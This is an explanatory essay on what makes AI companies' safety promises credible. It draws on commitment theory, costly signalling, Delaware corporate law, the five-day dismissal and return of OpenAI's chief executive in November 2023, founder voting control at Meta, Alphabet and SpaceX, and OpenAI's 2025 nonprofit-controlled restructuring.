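# What makes an AI company's promises credible: boards, employees, users and outside enforcement

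## What makes a company's promise credible

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). All five have made public promises about how they will handle the technology, such as a promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written a public purpose into their legal structures.

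Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observed that much of global AI policy rests on voluntary action by large companies, and that a company faces no penalty for ignoring a voluntary measure. Keeping a safety promise may require a company to give up a product launch or its lead over a rival, and the people who run the company usually decide whether to keep it. How far anyone else can rely on the promise depends on who would find out about a breach and what they could do about it.

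### Commitment, credibility, trust and trustworthiness

A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, even when doing otherwise would be profitable. For example, "We will not release a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons" is a commitment, whereas "We will release our next model in spring" is only a plan, since the company expects to profit from carrying it out.

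A commitment is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it even once that requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a company promises not to release a certain kind of model and hands $1 billion to an independent body, which will give the money away if the company breaks its promise. Outsiders then have a reason to believe the promise whether or not they trust the chief executive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about powerful AI, defines a credible commitment as one that the other side believes will be kept. It adds that in game theory, the other side believes this because keeping the promise will be the rational choice when the time comes.

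Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a promise. A user who uploads her medical records because she believes a company's privacy policy trusts the company. Trustworthiness is a quality of the company, which is trustworthy if it deletes her records on the promised date even though nobody could ever check. People often trust firms that deceive them or distrust honest ones. A promise is credible when others have good reason to believe it will be kept. A company that cares only about money can make a credible promise if breaking it would cost more than it gained, while an honest founder may have no way to prove her honesty.

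### Why a sincere promise can fail

A promise can be made honestly and carefully and still be broken. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, using examples from government policy. In one, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents present the same problem. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it.

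Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan today includes an action that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period example, people make a decision in the first period that depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose a policy takes that decision as fixed, and so ignores the policy's influence on it. Choosing late gives the same result as the original plan only if the policy had no influence on people's decision, or if changing their decision would not have affected the outcome.

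Suppose a young AI company promises never to rush out a model to beat a competitor. The promise helps it recruit scientists who could earn more elsewhere and raise money from donors who worry about the technology. Five years later, the scientists have joined, the company has spent the donations, and a rival is about to launch. Breaking the promise now would not undo the recruitment it made possible. The founders may have been sincere when they made the promise, and they may be thinking about the long term when they break it. Kydland and Prescott argued that this kind of problem arises because nothing makes the later decision-maker consider how expectations of the decision affected what people did earlier, and they were explicit that short-sightedness does not cause it.

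People who foresee all this will discount the promise from the start, which hurts the promiser too. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government free to do what seems best each year ends up with higher prices and no less unemployment, because everyone anticipates its choice. It would do better if it could not choose. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about bargaining, quoted by Patell and Guest: one's power over an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and the enemy can see that. A company that wants people to believe its promises therefore has a selfish reason to give someone else the power to enforce them.

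Patell and Guest, writing about states, describe two further problems that also apply to companies. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the promiser today may look trivial after it has grown much richer or stronger. The type shift problem is that the promiser's aims can change, either because new people take charge or because the same people come to want different things. Evidence of a company's good intentions in 2020 is only weak evidence of its intentions in 2026 if it has new investors and a new board.

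### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without losing anything. Breaking a public promise usually risks at least some embarrassment, but vague wording can remove almost all of that risk. In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, leading AI companies agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but there is no agreed way to show that a company has failed to do so. Wang and colleagues had to create their own yes-or-no criteria before they could score the companies.

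A costly signal is an act by which a company would lose too much if it did not have the intention it claims, so outsiders can use it to tell sincere companies from insincere ones. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of signal from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by the political scientist Quek. The kinds differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does next.

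| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

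The last kind is the least familiar. Patell and Guest suggest escrow as one form of it. The promiser hands over assets at the start, gets them back by keeping the promise and loses them by breaking it.

Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. All four kinds made a sender more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when costs were low. The experiments measured what observers believed about states in international disputes, not whether anyone kept a promise. Patell and Guest give a reason to keep belief and promise-keeping separate. When the gain from cheating is very large, a cheat will willingly pay a sunk cost to look honest, because the money is gone whether or not it cheats later. An expensive testing laboratory may therefore persuade the public without changing what the company will want to do when a profitable model fails its tests.

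Real cases are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue that it could not recover. They contrasted this with the "system card" that OpenAI published with its model GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and testing. They thought the rush that ChatGPT's launch had set off among competitors overshadowed that signal. The comparison later led to a quarrel between Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A more recent possible example is from April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks,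 and gave access to selected technology partners. Forgone sales are a real cost, but outsiders cannot easily tell how large it was, and a company may also have commercial reasons to delay a launch or choose its first customers carefully.

### A simple test

The following test is only an illustration. It helps to keep the parts of the problem separate, and nobody has measured its terms for a real company. Let *K* be the cost to the company of keeping a promise, *p* the chance that someone notices a breach, *q* the chance that someone with power then acts on it, and *L* the loss that this person or body can impose. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

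*K* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Suppose that delaying an unsafe model would cost a company $500 million in lost sales, and that enforcement would cost it $2 billion if it broke its promise to delay. If a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered (*p* = 0.5), and a discovered breach has a 20% chance of leading to enforcement (*q* = 0.2), the expected loss is $200 million. This is less than the cost of delay, so the company breaks its promise. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the expected loss rises to $1.08 billion, and the company keeps its promise.

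Because the terms multiply, a weakness in one can cancel strength in another. In the first case, making detection certain while leaving *q* at 0.2 raises the expected loss only to $400 million, and the company still breaks its promise. If *q* rises to 0.6 instead and the chance of detection stays at 50 percent, the expected loss is $600 million and the company keeps its promise. Once keeping the promise costs more than $2 billion, no amount of monitoring or resolve is enough, since the company would rather take the full penalty. A promise that was safe when a laboratory was small can therefore fail when it is large, even if its leaders' character hasn't changed, because there is more to gain from breaking the promise.

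The most important thing missing from the formula is that some leaders value the mission itself. If the people in charge would pay $400 million of the company's money to avoid betraying its purpose, that sum belongs on the right-hand side. In the first case it changes the result, because $200 million plus $400 million exceeds $500 million. Many people who found or join AI companies say they have such motives, and there is no reason to assume they are all pretending. But outsiders cannot observe the figure, and a leader for whom it is zero has good reason to claim otherwise. The company also loses a sincere leader's motive when that leader leaves.

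The formula also treats the company as one person, although an executive may collect a bonus for breaking a promise while stockholders bear the loss. It takes *q* as given, even though enforcing a promise can harm the enforcer. For example, a board that dismisses a popular chief executive may wreck the company it is trying to protect. And some promises ought to lapse because the facts have changed, so a high rate of promise-keeping is not always good.

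### Boards, duties and legal forms

Company law determines who holds much of the power to enforce a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many other American companies, incorporated in Delaware, so that state's law matters most here. A Delaware corporation's board manages the business or directs the people who do. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board oversees long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors and can remove them. Investors in a start-up often negotiate for board seats, which *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes as a way to reduce the risk of putting money into a young company. A board can therefore be the strongest check on a chief executive, but much depends on who chose its members and what they want.

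A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. Directors of Delaware corporations owe two such duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. Carelessness usually breaches the duty of care only if it amounts to gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the directors generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. A board that drops an expensive safety promise after a careful discussion therefore seldom has to fear a lawsuit from its stockholders.

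An organization's legal form determines whom its directors owe these duties to. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. The state attorney general usually has the power to police its directors. An ordinary company exists for its stockholders. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), its directors may consider other people's interests only when doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests. A stockholder challenged that view in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), arguing that Meta's directors should consider the harm their decisions did to the wider economy. The Delaware court held that the directors owed their duties to Meta and its stockholders, although the judge noted that founders may set up a company differently.

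A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives outsiders little power to enforce that balance. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only stockholders can sue. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth $2 billion. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to abandon this form by removing the requirement for a supermajority vote.

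MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, but in July 2026 the court held that this rule does not bind directors who must also balance other interests, and it dismissed the case. As Cooley points out, the directors won because the plaintiffs had attacked only the search for a better price and had not alleged any failure to consider the public benefit. The public benefit form therefore gives directors room to put the mission ahead of money, which can reduce the legal risk of keeping a promise, but it does much less to punish directors who choose the money.

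### Voice and exit

People without a board seat can use voice or exit, two responses to an organisation's decline that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice means complaining from within, as when an employee signs a petition or a user writes to the company. Exit means leaving, by resigning or cancelling a subscription. Hirschman saw that each can strengthen or weaken the other. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then hears fewer complaints. Loyalty keeps some of them in place long enough to argue. In the terms of the test, an insider who speaks up mainly raises *p*, the chance that someone notices a breach. Departures raise *L*, but very little if the company can easily replace the people it loses.

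## The board's power to dismiss the chief executive

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no employee or user can do. If a chief executive breaks a safety promise or hides facts that would reveal the breach, the directors can replace them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

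### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of its examples, a board may overrule its managers whenever it likes, but a board that knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, for fear of choosing something worse. The managers then have real authority, even though the board still has formal authority.

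In their model, the superior learns what each possible project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. One who doesn't know them accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes. If neither knows, nothing happens. The superior's expected payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − *g*(*E*)

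Here *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is her cost of learning the facts. Suppose a board knows the facts 20% of the time and its managers know them 90% of the time. The board's choice prevails in 20% of cases, the managers' choice prevails in 72%, and nothing happens in the other 8%. Following the managers' choice does little harm if they want nearly the same things as the board (*α* close to 1), but a lot if the board wants caution and they want growth.

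Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority towards subordinates. Their basic model does not need a right to resign, because the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. They noted that resignation becomes important when the superior's choice can leave the subordinate much worse off. This could happen at OpenAI.

### The argument for relying on the board

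The case for treating the board as a guardian of the company's promises has three premises:

1. The board learns what matters, including things the chief executive would rather it did not know.
2. Its members put the mission above money.
3. A dismissal holds.

If all three premises are true, a chief executive tempted to break a promise expects to lose his job if he does, so he has a selfish reason to keep the promise. In the terms of the earlier test, the premises concern the chance of detection (*p*), the chance that someone acts (*q*) and the loss that follows (*L*).

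OpenAI in 2023 should have been a favourable case for a board's power to dismiss the chief executive. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described its nonprofit's board as the governing body for all the company's activities. Altman had no block of votes that would let him replace directors. Three of the six directors were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The other three were Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman, the chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

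### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors, a bare majority of the six-member board, signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. That evening they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and she agreed to serve as interim chief executive.

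The board announced its decision on Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He was to keep his job but resigned the same day. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, an employee asked whether a particular event had prompted the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not go into details.

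By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, was preparing an alternative. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, already had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the departing team, according to internal documents from a later trial reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The staff also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was now in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale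 or a lower price, according to the same report, as quoted by The Loadstar.

Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. The directors turned him down that night and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

In a letter that appeared on Monday, the signatories told the directors to resign and reinstate both men, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of a position for everyone. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Lower figures in other accounts, such as nearly 670 out of 700 in Fan and Nguyen, come from earlier in the day. The Associated Press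 obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track at the $86 billion valuation.

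### What the directors knew

OpenAI's board had no regular way of finding out what went on inside the company, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Directors relied on Altman's reports and on people they happened to know. Employees had once been able to talk to directors during office hours, but these lapsed during the pandemic.

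Most of what they did learn came from two executives. Murati complained to Toner that Altman made different promises to different people, and she gave Sutskever screenshots to support her complaints. Sutskever recalled that D'Angelo asked him to put these into a memo. The 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence in October 2025, records him saying that he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

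Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that much of the memo was second-hand. It stated that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once led, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of a review process for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether the model had gone through the process. He testified that he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

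The accusations may still be true. Murati repeated the core of them under oath in evidence played at the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose. Her concern was "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors therefore had good evidence that two of the most senior people in the company distrusted its leader, but much weaker evidence about which of his statements were untrue.

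The information also reached the board late. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He thought it worth raising only after several directors had left for unrelated reasons. If a board seems loyal to the chief executive, insiders may see no point in speaking against him, and directors may take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

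A quarrel over a research paper added to the distrust. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic but also praised OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. Altman objected that criticism from a director did more damage than criticism from outside the company. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave the board. According to 中国企业家杂志, Altman then told Sutskever that another director also thought Toner should go. When Sutskever asked that director, she denied saying so and said she had not yet read the paper.

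Altman's complaint was reasonable, since a director who publicly praises a competitor can make her own company's work harder. But if Hao's account is right, the way he pursued it was the kind of behaviour that worried the directors. The quarrel also affected the balance of power, because a vote to dismiss Altman would probably have tied at three to three if a friend of his had taken Toner's seat.

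### Whether they put the mission above money

The independent directors had no shares to lose, and they held out for several days while investors threatened to sue. During the negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-than-human AI that OpenAI aimed to build. When executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would go against its mission, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the remark in his deposition.

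Many employees were outraged by the idea that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but the idea follows from the mission the board had a duty to serve. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company is only a means to that end. If the board would never accept the company's destruction, anyone able to threaten the company could stop the board from enforcing the mission. Sutskever agreed that destroying the company could conceivably be right in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that November 2023 was not such a case. His objection has some force, because the directors had not shown that the world would be safer if OpenAI's researchers did the same work at Microsoft.

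OpenAI's lawyer suggested a different motive. Over the weekend of the crisis, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled that the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all, but he did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks were very brief and ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. To a critic, this looks like a director trying to hand the company to a rival she had just praised in print. It could also be what a mission-minded board would do, since OpenAI's purpose does not require OpenAI itself to achieve it. The account rests on Sutskever's memory alone, two years later, when he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

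The premise about money holds fairly well for these directors. They had no financial stake, but they lacked the experience to carry out a dismissal. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors kept the legal right to decide throughout, and Altman could not return until they agreed. But they had lost the cooperation of the people who would have had to carry out their decision.

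Microsoft's offer made a mass departure much easier. A threat to resign is often a bluff, because the person making it has to find new work and may lose unvested shares. But Microsoft, a rich company, had promised to hire everyone and would have kept the team together under the same leader. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor, Courthouse News reported. Although Microsoft had no formal authority in these matters, he also played a part in choosing the next board. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged discussing with colleagues 14 possible directors who might join if Altman returned.

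The pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but nobody has shown how many of them signed the letter because of it. Some admired him, and others may have feared for their work or followed their colleagues. The board had also told employees almost nothing to justify dismissing him. The letter is therefore poor evidence that Altman had been candid with his directors, especially since few signatories could have seen the memo.

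Murati's change of position hurt the board badly. She had supplied much of the evidence and accepted the top job, and the directors expected her to reassure the staff. But Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could make its decision legitimate.

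Secrecy explains much of why Altman's dismissal failed. The directors feared that he would block his removal if he heard of it, so they sounded out neither Microsoft nor the rest of the executive team. This protected Thursday's vote, but it meant that on Friday nobody with influence over the staff was ready to defend the decision, while Altman could call people who had trusted him for years. A board in this position may have to choose between acting without support and consulting people in a way that alerts the chief executive. It could reduce this problem by having an outside lawyer collect evidence and by agreeing terms with a successor before it votes. This board was inexperienced, so its failure does not show that a well-prepared board would also have failed.

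The dismissal had some lasting effects. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and the company had agreed to an independent review of what happened before he returned. But other chief executives would have seen him get his job back in less than a week and most of the directors who had removed him lose their seats.

### The review and the case for each side

In December 2023 a committee made up of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct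 "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

Based on this, the new board declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). According to Coinlive, when the two repeated their criticism publicly that spring, Taylor and Summers rejected their account and regretted that Toner was reviving matters the review had settled.

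The directors' defenders can argue that a board depends on what its chief executive tells it, so one who misleads it about any subject prevents it from acting as a check. Toner told the court in 2026 that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By Field's account, the alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its start-up fund and the release of products including ChatGPT. These allegations can be consistent with WilmerHale's findings, because a director can have no complaint about the safety of any product and still conclude that she would not hear about a problem if there were one.

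Altman's defenders can answer that the board never proved a particular lie and relied on evidence that its main author had not checked. Altman told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Murati stood by her criticisms when she testified, but described them as "completely management related". Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal and said he had signed the staff letter to save the company. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had failed to be candid about, and called the board's conduct "amateur city".

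Much of the disagreement is about how much proof the board needed. A court needs evidence of a specific wrong before it punishes someone, but a board can remove a chief executive simply because it no longer believes him. OpenAI's directors had enough grounds if sincere distrust was sufficient. But the outcome depended on persuading employees and investors, and the directors did not have a case ready that would do so.

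### What a board's statement of confidence tells outsiders

A board's statement of confidence in its chief executive is weak evidence if the board would make it whether or not he deserved it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board would declare confidence in 95% of cases where he had been honest with it and in 80% of cases where he had not. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that he had been honest should raise that estimate only to about 54% after the declaration. Boards publicly declare distrust much less often. If the board would do so in 1% of the honest cases and 10% of the dishonest ones, the outsider's estimate should instead fall to about 9%.

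The statement of November 2023 put an $86 billion share sale at risk, and most of the directors behind it lost their seats. That is good evidence that they meant it. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board to have acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the directors could have been sincere and still wrong, and their wording was too vague for outsiders to check. Lopatto, who covered the trial for the technology site The Verge, remembered people speculating at the time that Altman had done something criminal.

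The new board risked much less when it declared "full confidence" in Altman in March 2024. Two of its three members owed their seats to the deal that had brought him back, and declaring distrust would have reopened a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. The board did have the results of a large investigation, which most boards don't have. Publishing the full report would have let readers check the conclusion against the evidence, and the directors' reputations would have suffered if the two didn't match. The directors may have had good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting witnesses, but outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust.

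The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, which now oversees a public benefit corporation, in September 2026. He has been careful not to offer this kind of reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

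### Founders who control the votes

At Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, directors face an obstacle that OpenAI's did not. Founders at all three hold special shares that carry ten votes each. If one person owns a fraction *s* of a company in such shares, and every other share carries one vote, that person's share of the votes is

10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

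If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, owning 13% of the company gives him about 60% of the votes, and owning anything above one eleventh (about 9.1%) gives him a majority. Since stockholders elect the directors, a founder with a majority can replace a board that turns against him.

| Company | Who holds the votes | Approximate share of votes, 2025 | Chief executive |
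|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52% | Sundar Pichai |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 79% | Musk |

The SpaceX figure predates both the merger with xAI and the company's plans to sell shares to the public in 2026, either of which could change it.

Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote all the other stockholders of the company they run. Their boards may still have the formal right to dismiss them, but directors who tried could expect to lose their seats. Alphabet's founders no longer run the company, and its board could dismiss Pichai if Page and Brin did not object. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other stockholders would have the deciding votes.

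Founder control can make a safety promise easier to keep, because a founder whom nobody can remove can give up profit for it even if other investors are furious. An ordinary chief executive might lose his job for doing the same. But the promise then depends on what one person wants, and outsiders have no one to appeal to if he changes his mind. Altman made a similar point against Musk at the trial. He testified that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He also said that when Musk sought control of the young company, his co-founders asked what would happen to it when he died. By Altman's account, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

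## A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid dependence on one person by creating it as a nonprofit in 2015. When they added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research, the nonprofit kept control of it. The nonprofit's directors serve the public, so they can make the business give up profit for safety without wronging anyone they serve. But the public cannot vote them out, so someone else has to hold them to the mission if they neglect it.

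### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review that October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

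The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's initial stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI said it needed the new structure to raise capital and to attract and keep talented staff.

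The Foundation's percentage falls when OpenAI sells new shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%

or about $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring, and lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed its assessment.

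The Foundation's control comes from a separate kind of share, Class N, and doesn't depend on this percentage. These shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, although the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares.

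These protections last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a significant loss of its Class N rights. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan. The agreement doesn't let the office veto the plan, but the notice gives it time to go to court.

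The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. A tax filing valued that stock, including rights to further shares, at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun that year with about $14 million. OpenAI presents the link as an advantage, since the company's success will pay for charitable work. But a safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a Foundation with a $190 billion stake about $19 billion. For comparison, in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its directors could therefore sincerely come to believe that commercial caution harms the people they hope to help.

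### How the mission is supposed to govern safety

The management scholar Ebrahim (2026) pointed out that the board of a public benefit corporation normally decides how to weigh the public benefit against stockholders' interests and what to report about it. OpenAI Group's charter removes that freedom for "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. A director deciding whether to halt a profitable product on safety grounds would therefore breach the charter if she weighed the investors' loss, whereas a director of another public benefit corporation should be able to explain how she weighed it.

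Not For Private Gain considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won. Its value depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A decision to stop a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but a decision about how many people watch a test might look like an ordinary budget question. The mission also does not always favour caution, because a director could argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI releases a risky model before a less careful competitor takes the lead. Courts rarely second-guess a board's judgment and would struggle to establish that she was really thinking about revenue.

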